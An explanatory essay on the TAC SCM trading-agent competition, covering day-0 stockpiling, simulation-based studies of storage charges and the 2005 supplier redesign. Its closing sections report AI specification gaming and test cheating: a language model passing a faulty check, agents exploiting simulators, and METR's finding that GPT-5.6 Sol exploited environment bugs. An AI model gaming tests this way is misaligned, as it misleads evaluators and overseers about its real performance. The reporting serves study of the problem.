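After the 2004 tournament, the Michigan team simulated the game at different storage charges to see whether any would have stopped agents stockpiling. Higher charges reduced first-day orders, but even at 320% a year agents ordered roughly a third of all supply that day, and they almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, concluded that no reasonable setting would have been likely to achieve the organisers' aim. Empirical mechanism design means choosing rules by simulating the equilibrium behaviour that each setting would produce. The team's evidence is strong for charges on stock held, the kind the organisers had adopted, but it doesn't cover other kinds of rule.

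### Rule-making as a two-stage game

Kiekintveld and colleagues reported the simulations in their analysis of the 2004 tournament. They wanted to know whether higher storage charges reduce the incentive to buy early, whether the heavy ordering of 2004 was a rational response to the new rules, and whether any charge could have cut it to an acceptable level.

The team treats rule-making as a game with two stages. The designer moves first and sets a parameter θ (theta), in this case the yearly storage charge. The agents all see θ and then choose their strategies simultaneously. Each value of θ therefore creates a different game among the agents:

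Γ(θ) = [I, {Sᵢ}, {uᵢ(s, θ)}]

Here I is the set of agents, Sᵢ is the set of strategies open to agent i, and uᵢ(s, θ) is agent i's profit when the agents play strategy profile s under setting θ. The storage charge changes the agents' profits but not their strategy sets, so they can still order as much as they like on day 0.

The designer judges a setting θ by the equilibrium s*(θ) it leads to. If W measures how good an outcome is for the designer, the designer's problem is to choose the θ that maximizes W(s*(θ), θ).

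A game can have several equilibria, in which case Kiekintveld and colleagues assume the worst one for the designer. Suppose one charge leads to two equilibria, with total day-0 orders of 1.5 and 4.0 units, and another leads to a single equilibrium with 3.0. A designer who wants low orders and assumes the worst picks the second charge, but one who thought the first charge's two equilibria equally likely would expect 2.75 units from it and might pick it instead. Kiekintveld and colleagues allow for such averaging when there is some basis for the probabilities. If a game has no equilibrium, they use the profiles in which agents have the least to gain by switching strategies.

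For the supply-chain game, the researchers set W to 1 if total day-0 orders stay at or below a chosen limit in every equilibrium, and to 0 otherwise. W leaves out profit, so a storage charge that ended stockpiling by ruining all six manufacturers would count as a success. The researchers had to consider profits separately.

### Six order sizes and 462 profiles

All the simulated agents were copies of Deep Maize. The tournament version asked for 11,800 units of each component from each supplier on day 0, spread over several delivery dates. The team multiplied these quantities by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5 and changed nothing else in the agent. Testing several order sizes, which the 2003 experiments had not done, let the team see how far orders would shrink under a changed rule.

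Total day-0 procurement is the sum of the six agents' multipliers and can range from 0 to 9. One unit is 11,800 components from each supplier, or about 11% of the 110,000 that the supplier can make in a game. A total of 3.0 therefore commits about a third of all supply, and 9.0 commits nearly all of it.

Only the number of agents using each multiplier matters, so one can picture a profile as a row of six agents with five dividers separating the six multipliers. The row has 11 places, and choosing which five hold dividers fixes the profile:

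11! / (5! × 6!) = 462

If it mattered which agent used which multiplier, there would be 6⁶, or 46,656.

The team studied storage charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200% a year. With 462 profiles for each charge, there were 2,310 combinations. Simulating each one 30 times, as in the 2003 experiments, would take 69,300 games. The team ran 2,670 games in six months, and at that pace the full set would have taken 13 years. Those games covered about 10% of the combinations, averaging roughly 12 games each.

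### Estimating equilibria from a tenth of the game

The team used two approaches to get around the missing data. For both, it first chose ten random profiles at each storage charge and played five to ten games with each.

One approach was to learn a function that predicts profits in profiles nobody has simulated, and the team tried three versions. Quadratic regression fits a single curved surface to all the sampled profits. Locally weighted averaging predicts the profit in a new profile by averaging the sampled profits, with more weight on profiles similar to the new one. Locally weighted linear regression also gives similar profiles more weight but fits a sloping surface, so it can follow a trend.

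The team could calculate the equilibria of the quadratic version directly. For the other two versions, it used replicator dynamics, a procedure from evolutionary game theory. The procedure starts with a population that uses every strategy to some extent, then repeatedly increases the share using strategies that earn more than average. If the shares settle, the resulting mixture is a candidate equilibrium.

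The other approach was a best-first search for profiles in which no agent gains much by switching. Suppose agents with a multiplier of 0.6 earn $2 million each in some profile and, in simulations, one of them earns $3 million by switching to 0.3 and $5 million by switching to 0.9. The largest known gain is then $3 million, from the switch to 0.9. A switch to 1.2, not yet simulated, might gain more, so further testing can raise this figure but cannot lower it, apart from random error in the profits.

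At each step, the search picks the profiles with the smallest known gains from switching and simulates switches it has not yet tried. If a new switch turns out to be very profitable, the search moves on to another profile. It therefore concentrates on the profiles that seem most likely to be equilibria. It still takes many games, because a profile in which all six agents use the same multiplier has five possible switches, and one with three multipliers has 15.

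The team ran 12 to 32 rounds of this search at each storage charge. The predicted range ran from the lowest to the highest total orders among all profiles whose largest known gain was below $2.5 million. Kiekintveld and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot rule out other equilibria among the profiles it never reached.

### What happened as the charge rose

All the methods predicted lower day-0 orders at higher storage charges. Kiekintveld and colleagues found it encouraging that such different techniques agreed. But the methods were not fully independent, since the three learned functions used the same ten random profiles that the search started from.

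The table converts the main results into quantities of parts. The last column assumes that suppliers fill the orders and that agents can match all their components.

| Case | Total multiplier | Units per supplier and component | Share of supply | PCs these parts could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% charge, lowest prediction | 3.0 | 35,400 | 32% | 141,600 |
| 100% charge, highest prediction | 4.5 | 53,100 | 48% | 212,400 |
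| 320% charge, lowest | 2.7 | 31,860 | 29% | 127,440 |
| 320% charge, highest | 3.3 | 38,940 | 35% | 155,760 |
| Target | below 2.0 | below 23,600 | below 21% | below 94,400 |

After the organisers raised the storage charge, it averaged 100% in the 2004 tournament. At that level, the methods predicted that agents would commit between a third and a half of all supply on day 0. The tournament agents ordered somewhat more than the highest prediction. Kiekintveld and colleagues conclude that undesirably heavy early buying was rational under the new rules, but some of the buying above the predicted level may have been a mistake by teams that designed their agents for the much lower charge of the qualifying round. Other agents may also have had more reason than Deep Maize to buy early, because they were worse at buying later.

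The target of 2.0 was already a compromise, since the team would have preferred even lower orders. Orders were slightly above this target in the 2003 games in which Deep Maize blocked its rivals, at about 27,000 units per supplier and component, or 2.3 on this scale.

To find a charge that would reach the target, the team extended the upper end of the search's range in a straight line beyond 200%. The line fell below 2.0 at a charge of 320%. New simulations at that charge gave a range of 2.7 to 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200%. The straight-line estimate was too low because the relationship had flattened out.

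Kiekintveld and colleagues do not explain the flattening, but the size of the remaining orders suggests a reason. At a total of 3.0, the six agents have ordered parts for about 142,000 PCs. Under the demand limits of 2003, customers would want about 185,000 even if demand stayed at its minimum throughout the game. The agents can therefore expect to find buyers for everything they have ordered, and they lose little by ordering before they know the demand. They still have to pay to store the parts until the factory needs them, but Deep Maize already spread out its deliveries, which reduces that cost. A higher charge makes an agent drop the orders it is least sure of using, but it is hard to make the agent drop the rest.

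Even with storage at 320%, an order would still be worth placing on day 0 if it were timed to arrive within about 12 days of use. In the example from the previous section, buying a CPU early saved 180. A 100% storage charge would use up that saving in 40 days, and a 320% charge would use it up in about 12.

Such a charge also hurts agents that don't stockpile, because every manufacturer has to hold some parts and finished PCs. Profits in the simulations at 320% were almost always negative. In the 2004 final, FreeAgent won with a profit of $10.28 million after paying $7.14 million for storage. If its storage had cost 3.2 times as much, it would have lost about $5.4 million. By the same calculation, all six finalists would have lost money, including Botticelli, which held hardly any stock. The agents would have reduced their inventories in response, but they would have needed large cuts to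 afford storage.

### The consistency theorem

Vorobeychik and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the method's estimate of the best parameter setting is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true best setting as the amount of simulated data grows without limit.

Such a result needs conditions. Suppose that in some profile the most an agent could gain by switching to another multiplier is exactly zero. The profile is then an equilibrium, but the estimated gain will be slightly above or below zero by chance. If this profile has the highest day-0 orders, that error determines whether the storage charge passes the designer's test. More games make the error smaller, but the estimate can still fall on either side of zero. The games also have to cover the profiles that matter, because playing the same tenth of the profiles a million times would not reveal a profitable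 switch into one of the others.

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, not how many games are needed for a reliable answer. The storage study was far from that limit, with about 12 games per sampled profile and most profiles not sampled at all. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, later tested how well players do when they choose strategies from noisy estimates of a game. When players treated the estimated equilibrium as exact, the quality of their choices fell quickly as noise increased. They did better with methods that spread their predictions over more possible outcomes. This supports the team's decision to report a range of nearly stable profiles for each storage charge rather than a single best estimate.

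Even with unlimited data, the method would find the best storage charge only for a tournament among six copies of Deep Maize that differ in the size of their day-0 orders.

### How much the evidence supports

The finding that a 320% charge would not have worked holds for every equilibrium in the range, because even the lowest total, 2.7, was well above the target. Finding more equilibria would not have changed this result under the rule of assuming the worst one, since an extra equilibrium cannot improve the worst case. The charge would have met the target only if every apparently stable profile in the range were actually unstable and all the true equilibria were below 2.0.

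The tolerance of $2.5 million makes errors of this kind possible. First and third place in the 2004 final were only $3.8 million apart, so an agent could have a good reason to leave a profile that the team counted as stable. Random error in the profits adds to the problem. Both problems cast doubt on the exact endpoints of 2.7 and 3.3, but only a large, systematic error would bring the whole range below 2.0.

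The simulations used a single agent's strategies, which probably made stockpiling look less attractive than it was for rivals that were worse at buying parts later in the game. The multiplier also changed how much the agent ordered but not when the parts arrived. A real team facing a high storage charge could have ordered just as much and asked for later delivery, which would have left day-0 procurement even higher than in the simulations.

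Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The simulated agents could not move their large orders to day 1, as UMTac-04 did with most of its non-CPU parts after FreeAgent blocked it. If a high charge or another rule had led agents to do this, day-0 orders would have met the target, but the agents would have committed almost as early as before. The experiment also left out blocking, which had reduced day-0 orders in 2003, and did not let agents sit the game out. An agent that buys and sells nothing breaks even, which at 320% would have been better than the simulated agents usually did, so some could have gained by withdrawing. Orders would then have fallen, but a charge that drove firms out of business would not have helped the organisers study how firms run a supply chain.

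The main limitation is that the team varied only the storage charge. The conclusion that "no reasonable parameter settings" would have worked therefore applies only to that charge, with the 2004 price formula and the other rules held fixed. The failure of high storage charges is not evidence against changing the low day-0 prices or charging for early orders, as in the two-firm example in the first section. The organisers replaced the supplier rules for 2005.

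The study therefore gives good reason to think that another increase in the storage charge would have been a mistake. The organisers could not have had its results in time, though, because they raised the charge between rounds of a tournament that lasted about six weeks, and the simulations took six months.

### Later work on simulation-based design

In the storage study, people picked the five charges and then tried a sixth. Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007), in *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, instead used a search algorithm, simulated annealing, to choose settings. It proposes a setting, approximates an equilibrium, scores the result and proposes another. It sometimes accepts a worse setting to avoid getting stuck near the first good one. They applied it to two-player problems such as an auction in which two roommates bid for the bigger bedroom and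 the winner compensates the loser. Most of the resulting designs were nearly as good as the best known ones made by hand, or better. Unlike TAC SCM, these games were small enough for a program to solve repeatedly.

Later work put firmer limits on the error. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2020) extends the statistical guarantees for estimated equilibria to the choice of rules when the designer has a finite list of settings. For other cases it uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide which setting to try next. This method is a heuristic and lacks the same guarantee.

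Some designers cannot simulate the agents' profits. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) assumes that the designer sees only what strategies the agents play at each setting and has no model of what they want. It also assumes that the agents play an equilibrium and that their preferences have a fairly regular mathematical form. The equilibrium assumption would be hard to justify in TAC SCM, where teams rewrite their agents overnight.

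Work from 2025 has focused on larger problems and on reusing data. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) deals with large populations, including bidders in large auctions. A mean-field approximation replaces individual opponents with the overall distribution of their behaviour, so it is less suitable for a game with only six manufacturers.

*Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) is closer to the storage problem. It trains one model to predict payoffs across a range of rule settings, so games simulated under one setting also help predict payoffs under the others. In a case study of a sponsored search auction, where advertisers compete for places beside search results, a version that accounted for each player's private information extrapolated well to new settings. A designer can search such a model for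 good rules and then for better strategies under those rules, without running more simulations.

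## The 2005 redesign of the supplier rules

The organisers rebuilt the supplier side of the game for 2005. Suppliers now considered all of a day's requests together before setting prices, so agents could no longer buy a year's supply at half the base price on day 0. First-day orders in the 2005 final were at most about 12% of what suppliers could make in a game, compared with 25% in the 2003 final and 64% in the 2003 heat where every agent stockpiled. The 2005 winner, TacTex-05, still ordered far more on the first day than any other finalist, because records of earlier games showed that early orders would be cheap against those opponents.

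### How suppliers handled requests

According to He and colleagues, the organisers wanted to reduce the "lottery effect" in dealing with suppliers, discourage day-0 stockpiling and deter agents from requesting parts they did not mean to buy.

Under the new rules, a supplier collects the day's requests and then looks for the combination of offers that roughly maximizes its revenue (Benisch, Sardinha and colleagues, 2006, *CMieux*). Blocking had depended on getting ahead of rivals in the supplier's random draw, which was no longer possible once the supplier considered the requests together.

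Suppliers also began to reserve some capacity for future business, so a group of stockpilers could no longer book nearly all of a supplier's output for the year, and an agent that waited could still find parts to buy.

A supplier now also calculates its free capacity by assuming that it will make each order as late as the due date allows. If agents order 10,000 units for day 60, the supplier sets aside roughly days 40 to 60 and leaves the earlier days free. An agent that needs parts by day 30 can still get them, whereas in 2003 it might have waited months behind larger orders. He et al. report that significant delivery delays disappeared. Their agent could now count parts on order, as well as parts in stock, when deciding which customers to serve.

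An agent could still send each supplier ten requests a day, but was now limited to five for each component. Each request also included a reserve price, the most the agent would pay, so an agent could ask for a large quantity without receiving an offer it would have to refuse as too expensive.

A huge request could still raise the prices the supplier quoted to other agents that day. Benisch and colleagues say the reputation rule was meant to discourage this. Each supplier divided the quantity an agent had bought by the quantity the supplier had been willing to sell it. If the ratio fell below a minimum, the agent got worse prices and had more trouble obtaining parts. An agent that asked for 85,000 units and took 14,000, the most Deep Maize could have accepted from one of its 2003 blocks, would have had a ratio of about 16%. Benisch and colleagues made a perfect reputation one of their agent's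 goals.

### The new price on day 0

As in 2003, a component cost less when more of the supplier's capacity was free before the due date. But the supplier now subtracted the current day's requests before it calculated the free share:

price = b × (1 − δ × free share)

Here b is the base price and δ (delta) is the largest possible discount. This example uses a δ of 0.5, as in 2003, and ignores the capacity that suppliers hold back. On day 0, six agents each ask the same supplier for the same quantity of a component with a base price of 1,000, due in 60 days. The supplier can make 30,000 units in that time. The table shows what the agents pay and, if all six accept, what a very small request made the next day for the same delivery date would cost.

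| Each agent asks for | Share of capacity | 2003, day 0 | 2003, day 1 | 2005, either day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 500 | 550 | 550 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| 4,500 | 90% | 500 | 950 | 950 |

In 2003, supplier prices jumped after the first day, and they jumped most when every agent stockpiled. Under the 2005 rule, agents that stockpile pay higher prices because of the scarcity they create. An agent that waits a day pays about the same price and can see the first customer requests before ordering.

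In 2004, the price already rose with the size of an order. The 2005 rule also counted rivals' requests from the same day, so the first day was cheap only if agents did not crowd into it. *TacTex-05* (Pardoe, Stone and VanMiddlesworth, 2006) describes the guarantee of lowest prices on the first day as an unintended feature that the 2005 rules eliminated.

### How TacTex-05 chose its first orders

Agents still started with empty warehouses, and prices for some delivery dates could still be lowest on day 0, depending on what the other five agents ordered. TacTex-05, the University of Texas entry, tried to learn from experience when this would happen. On the last day of the tournament, the same six agents played 16 games, and many of them placed similar opening orders each time.

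1. After a game, TacTex-05 used the server's log to reconstruct the state of every supplier. From this it could calculate the price of any request that an agent might have sent. It left out its own requests and orders so that it would not adapt to itself.
2. It averaged these prices over past games in a table with an entry for each component, request date and delivery date.
3. On day 0 it listed the parts needed to keep its factory fully busy for 80 days, assuming equal numbers of all 16 PC models. On day 1 it revised the list using the first customer requests.
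4. It ordered a delivery immediately if the table showed that waiting would cost more. It always requested parts for the first 20 days on day 0, in case they ran out. For later deliveries, it waited until day 1 if the expected price then was less than 3% higher, because knowing something about demand was worth a small price increase.
5. It grouped the deliveries into the permitted number of requests, choosing the dates that minimised the combined cost of parts and storage.

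The organisers ran two games at a time, and for the first pair TacTex-05 had data only on the previous day's opponents. Its first-day orders jumped after that pair and kept rising, to about 95,000 components a game, while its second-day orders fell almost to zero. Deep Maize averaged 40,000 on the first day, SouthamptonSCM 22,000 and Mertacor, from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, 18,000. The other two finalists each ordered somewhat less than Mertacor, so the six together ordered at most about 211,000 components on the first day. If nominal output was still 500 units a day, the suppliers could together make 1.76 million components in a game.

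Pardoe and colleagues suggest that the rise in TacTex-05's orders may have been self-reinforcing, since heavy buying on day 0 can raise later prices and make buying on day 0 look even better. But TacTex-05 excluded its own orders from the calculation, so any such feedback must have come through changes in its rivals' orders.

TacTex-05's large orders paid off after a delay. For about the first 40 days, it earned less than SouthamptonSCM and Mertacor, the next two finishers. It paid more for its parts during this period because it had to fit 80 days of deliveries into a few requests, and lowering the price of some deliveries raised the price of others. Between days 40 and 90, its parts were cheaper than theirs and its profits were much higher. After that, it and SouthamptonSCM earned similar amounts. TacTex-05 won with an average of $4.7 million a game, followed by SouthamptonSCM with $1.6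 million and Mertacor with $0.5 million.

In a second test, the same method led to the opposite behaviour. Pardoe and colleagues ran 30 games with two copies of TacTex-05 against four agents that had not reached the final day. Both copies began with the prices learned from the final, but only one kept updating them. That copy immediately cut its first-day orders to the minimum its program allowed, and it usually bought more on the second day. It earned a statistically significant $0.81 million more per game than the other copy, which kept ordering heavily on the first day.

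This experiment is the clearest evidence that the dominant exploit was gone. In 2003, stockpiling was an agent's best choice against most line-ups, and in Estelle and colleagues' simulations a poor choice about day 0 could cost as much as $10.6 million. In 2005, the best first order depended on the opponents, and the error in this experiment cost less than a tenth of that amount. The two figures come from different comparisons, so the ratio is only rough. Agents still had to consider one another at the start of the game, but they no longer all had reason to follow the same ruinous strategy of stockpiling.

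### Mixing long-term and short-term orders

For 2005, He and colleagues completely replaced the day-0 buying method of their agent, SouthamptonSCM. Parts ordered far ahead were generally cheaper, but demand might change before they arrived. Parts ordered at short notice cost more but matched demand better. The agent therefore split its five daily requests for each component between early and short-notice orders.

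The agent used one request for long-term needs, up to 120 days ahead. This covered a minimum daily need of 30 units of each CPU and 60 of each other component, enough for 120 PCs a day, or about a third of what the factory could build. The agent used the other four requests to cover the next 35 days and to check current prices. To estimate demand, it fitted a trend to the last ten days of customer requests and projected it ten days forward. The team chose 35 days because, in experiments, a longer period left the agent with too many unused parts and a shorter one let stocks run too low.

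CMieux, from Carnegie Mellon University, had no fixed division. Its team included Norman Sadeh, who had conceived the game. Each day CMieux compared many combinations of delivery dates to find gaps in the suppliers' order books where prices would be low. It tried to buy everything it needed for the next 20 days or so and a shrinking fraction of what it needed after that, then bought the rest as the days passed. It used any spare requests to get prices for the dates it had the least information about.

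CMieux's approach worked well for buying components. Benisch and colleagues examined 200 games from the second week of the seeding rounds and compared the five agents with the highest average scores. On average, the prices CMieux paid were significantly closer to the lowest price any agent paid in a game than those of the other four. CMieux was still eliminated in the semifinals, while TacTex-05 and MinneTAC, two of the agents it had outperformed in buying, reached the final.

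Component prices also remained hardest to predict at the start of the game, when CMieux's forecasting errors reached about 10% of the base price for parts due soon. A version of the agent allowed to send unlimited price enquiries also predicted poorly then. Benisch and colleagues attribute these errors to all six agents starting without parts and reacting to one another before prices had settled.

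### What separated strong agents from weak ones

Jordan and colleagues considered day-0 buying much less important after the redesign, and their 2007 study compared complete agents instead of first-day orders. For 2005 they used six agents that teams had released after the tournament. Having agents play in identical pairs, as in the Michigan team's travel-game study, reduced the number of profiles to 56. They ran 2,110 valid games and found no pure-strategy equilibrium, but they did find a symmetric mixed one. The table compares each agent's tournament result with its probability in that equilibrium.

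| Agent | Tournament result | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex | Won the final, $4.74M | 0.112 |
| Mertacor | Third, $0.55M | 0.376 |
| Deep Maize | Fourth, −$0.22M | 0.055 |
| MinneTAC | Fifth, −$0.31M | 0.057 |
| PhantAgent | Lost in the semifinals | 0.400 |
| GoBlueOval | Lost in the quarterfinals | 0 |

The strong agents in this analysis were those that did well against many line-ups. In 30 of the 35 profiles without Mertacor, the most profitable switch for any agent was to Mertacor. Most agents did badly against copies of themselves, though PhantAgent, from Bucharest, suffered least. Jordan and colleagues suggest that some agents had fixed habits about when to order parts, so copies interfered with each other. This resembles 2003 only to a limited extent, because agents that ordered at other times could now do better.

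The method put TacTex at a disadvantage. The released version did not carry information from one game to the next, so it could not adapt its opening orders as it had in the final. Because of the pairing, every agent also always faced at least one copy of itself, which a tournament entrant had no reason to prepare for.

The Michigan team changed Deep Maize between the 2006 semifinals and final, especially its procurement. In simulations, the earlier version did better. It formed a pure equilibrium with the 2006 versions of TacTex and PhantAgent when two agents ran each program. An agent that switched from the mixed equilibrium of these three programs to the later Deep Maize would have lost $0.95 million. This is some evidence that buying decisions could still affect the ranking, but the top three finishers in 2006 were only $2.3 million apart, and all three made a profit.

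Agents also improved quickly once the supplier rules stopped changing. In an equilibrium of the best 2005 programs, an agent that switched to one of the three leading 2006 programs would have gained between $4.2 million and $5.3 million under the 2005 rules.

### The competition after 2005

The organisers made only small changes for 2006. They adjusted the reputation rule and began telling agents at the start of each game who their opponents were. This could help an agent use what it had learned about those opponents' opening orders, even when the line-up changed between games. TacTex won again that year, with an average of $5.85 million.

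The basic design then remained stable, and the game led to a separate forecasting contest. *The 2007 TAC SCM Prediction Challenge* (Pardoe and Stone, 2010) describes this contest, in which agents received situations from actual games and competed only on the accuracy of their predictions.

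## What the episode shows about agents exploiting designed environments

Stockpiling broke no rule. The suppliers priced requests from TacTex and the agents that followed it as the specification said they would, and the agents earned the profits on which the organisers ranked them. Human teams found the tactic by reading the rules and studying each other's games. AI researchers have since collected many cases of learning systems that exploit their environments. Stockpiling resembles these cases in some ways, but the differences limit what we can learn from it about such systems.

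### Legal play, specification gaming and rule-breaking

A player can obey every rule of a game and still defeat its purpose. For example, a football team that is ahead can legally pass the ball around its own half until time runs out, even though this spoils the match.

In AI research, specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues gave this definition in 2020, and *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) restates it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the system's developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly. In one of their experiments, a language model is asked to write a program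 that passes a set of automatic checks, one of which expects a wrong answer. The model may submit nothing, but if its code passes every check, including the faulty one, it gets full marks for an incorrect program.

Rule-breaking means ignoring a stated prohibition or making the software do something its developers never specified. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second kind, a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues published in 2020. Two teams of simulated agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that favours actions that earn reward. The hiders learned to push ramps through a wall and out of the game. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Those agents were arguably gaming a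 specification too, so rule-breaking and specification gaming can overlap.

Stockpiling was legal. The published specification included both the price formula and the suppliers' draw, so teams could profit from them without exploiting a bug. By Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test, the agents were not gaming a specification, because TacTex's developers fully intended its huge first-day orders. The organisers had intended something else, but they had not built TacTex. They had asked teams for good supply-chain managers and measured the results by profit, so if anyone gamed a specification in 2003, it was the teams.

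Blocking is harder to judge than stockpiling. It seems worse, mainly because Deep Maize asked for far more than it meant to take, which Collins and colleagues would call "false demand". But the reputation rule penalised blocking without forbidding it, so an agent that accepted the penalty was still within the rules. Nor is insincerity cheating in a game that its designers built to encourage strategic behaviour.

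### Whether the score or the rules were wrong

Dharna and colleagues sort exploits by whether the fault is in the objective or the environment. One program learning to play Pokémon had a faulty objective. It earned a reward for each screen that looked new, so it stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the picture. In other cases, a gap in the environment lets an agent achieve a sound objective in a way nobody intended.

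Stockpiling looks like the result of a faulty environment rather than a faulty score. Making money is a reasonable goal for a manufacturer, and the organisers kept profit as the score through every revision, changing the supplier rules instead. Estelle and colleagues note that people in the competition had generally come to see the 2003 pricing rule as "a design flaw". The problem was hard to spot from the scores alone, because in the seeding rounds stockpilers were at the top of the table and the average agent made money. Someone had to look at when the agents bought their parts to see what was happening.

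But profit was also a stand-in for what the organisers wanted to study, which was skill in running a supply chain under uncertainty. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues that helps here. A stand-in score is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. Write P for an agent's expected profit and V for the expected value of what the organisers cared about. For any two strategies x and y, profit is unhackable if:

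P(y) > P(x) implies V(y) ≥ V(x)

In 2003 a team could raise its expected profit by replacing careful demand forecasting with one enormous order, so profit failed this test. The same score worked much better once the supplier rules changed, so whether agents can hack a score depends on the environment as well as on the score.

Baker's hide-and-seek game had the same ambiguity. Its first version had no boundaries, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the space and penalising agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues admit that they could have put the case in either category.

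The organisers changed other things in the 2005 redesign, so it also doesn't prove that the pricing rule was the whole problem. Collins and colleagues fault the original game for a second reason, which is that a fairly simple agent could do well just by keeping its factory busy. From 2005, customer demand in an average game was too low to absorb the output of six factories at full production. Some teams still entered agents that produced as much as possible, and price wars were common in that year's early rounds until those agents were eliminated. Some of the improvement in the game probably came from this change in demand.

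### When an exploit pays each agent and harms the group

The best evidence that stockpiling was individually profitable but collectively harmful comes from the Michigan simulations, in which most agents stockpiled in equilibrium and lost money. The tournament evidence is weaker, because teams in the worst heat may have lost some of their money by misjudging what the others would do. That heat could just as well illustrate that a tactic that works against weak opponents can fail badly against strong ones that also use it.

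The harm fell on one group, the six manufacturers. Idle factories and leftover parts were a waste, but when the manufacturers sold PCs for less than the parts had cost, some of the money they lost went to the simulated customers as lower prices. An organiser who cared about customers might have judged the outcome less harshly.

A designer also can't tell from the players' profits alone whether a tactic undermines the game. Blocking increased the players' profits overall, but the organisers still wanted to get rid of it.

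### How much the public logs mattered

Stockpiling took about a month to spread from one team to most of the field. Teams could study the public logs throughout, so they probably copied each other.

Anyone could work out the advantage of first-day stockpiling from the published price formula, as McMillen largely had before the tournament. TacTex placed its first large order before any tournament log existed. Jackaroo's different schedule of early orders suggests that its team had found a related idea independently. The logs may have helped teams less in finding the idea than in confirming that it was profitable and deciding how much to order.

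Elimination could also have increased the share of stockpilers in the later rounds, even without copying, because their high scores helped them survive. It cannot explain the change during the seeding rounds, when only two agents dropped out. Separating copying from independent discovery would require comparison with a similar tournament without public logs, and there is none in the 2003 record.

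Even if the logs did spread the tactic, hiding them would have made it harder for the organisers to find the fault. The Michigan team used the logs to establish who had stockpiled first and how much agents ordered in each heat. Hiding them would also have prevented TacTex's use of the logs in 2005, which was the kind of adaptation the competition was supposed to encourage.

### Penalties that leave the source in place

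The organisers twice tried to discourage a tactic by penalising it. Deep Maize still blocked despite the reputation rule of 2003, and agents still stockpiled after the storage charge rose fivefold in 2004. Agents could still gain a large advantage by acting on the first day, so they accepted the penalty or arranged their orders to reduce it.

Higher storage charges reduced first-day orders in the Michigan simulations, so the record does not show that penalties are useless. In the 2004 tournament, the teams' experience may have hidden a similar effect. The organisers also changed the price formula that year, so 2004 was partly a test of fixing the problem at its source, and that fix did not go far enough.

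The later rules combined both approaches and kept the reputation penalty. Suppliers held back about half of their future capacity, as Collins and colleagues describe, and agents had to pay 10% of the price when ordering. With so many changes, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Experiments with language models also support changing the environment, although the comparison is loose. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites tests of 13 models on tasks using software tools, in which hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task substantially reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

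Agents can also find a new exploit after designers fix an earlier one. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated battle game in which learning agents collected extra points by letting their enemies' shields recharge. After the researchers fixed this, the agents broke the simulator. TAC SCM had a milder version of this problem. Collins and colleagues believe that the redesign removed the manipulations that could subvert the game's purpose, but they report that agents still commonly manipulated prices. For example, an agent could make a few offers far below the going price to mislead rivals that saw only each day's highest and lowest prices.

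### The case for early buying

Buying early is ordinary business. Collins and colleagues themselves list "stocking up on components that are expected to be in low supply" among an agent's possible strategies. They also cite a report that Hewlett-Packard saved hundreds of millions of dollars on flash memory for its printers by managing a portfolio of purchasing contracts. On this view, TacTex took advantage of a bargain, as any competent buyer would.

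This defends the teams better than it defends the 2003 rules. Companies combine long-term contracts with later purchases because committing early is risky. With unlimited credit and free storage, the 2003 rules made first-day buying such a good bargain that agents had little reason to look for a sensible mix of early and later purchases.

The episode also gave the Michigan team a decision that affected the whole game but was simple enough to test with two or three strategies, which a better-balanced game might not have offered. Estelle and colleagues expected their methods to be useful for many other problems, and the later study of storage charges helped establish empirical mechanism design.

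Kiekintveld and colleagues, from the same team, nevertheless complain that the emphasis on early buying "detracted from other research problems", though they call the strategic interactions interesting. The designers had created the game to study those problems, and Collins and colleagues say the later redesign made it as interesting and challenging as they had originally intended.

The complaint is less fair about scheduling and bidding, which still got attention in 2003, notably from Brown University's team. Research on buying parts during the rest of the game suffered most. Collins and colleagues cite work by Andrews and colleagues (2008) that found skill in procurement to be the best predictor of an agent's overall performance, while skill in scheduling the factory did little to separate the agents. That result comes from the redesigned game, in which buying was harder, so it does not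 show what would have mattered in 2003. But it suggests that the first-day bargain let teams avoid the problem they could have learned the most from.

### Comparison with language models in 2025 and 2026

Cheating by a language model can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

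| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

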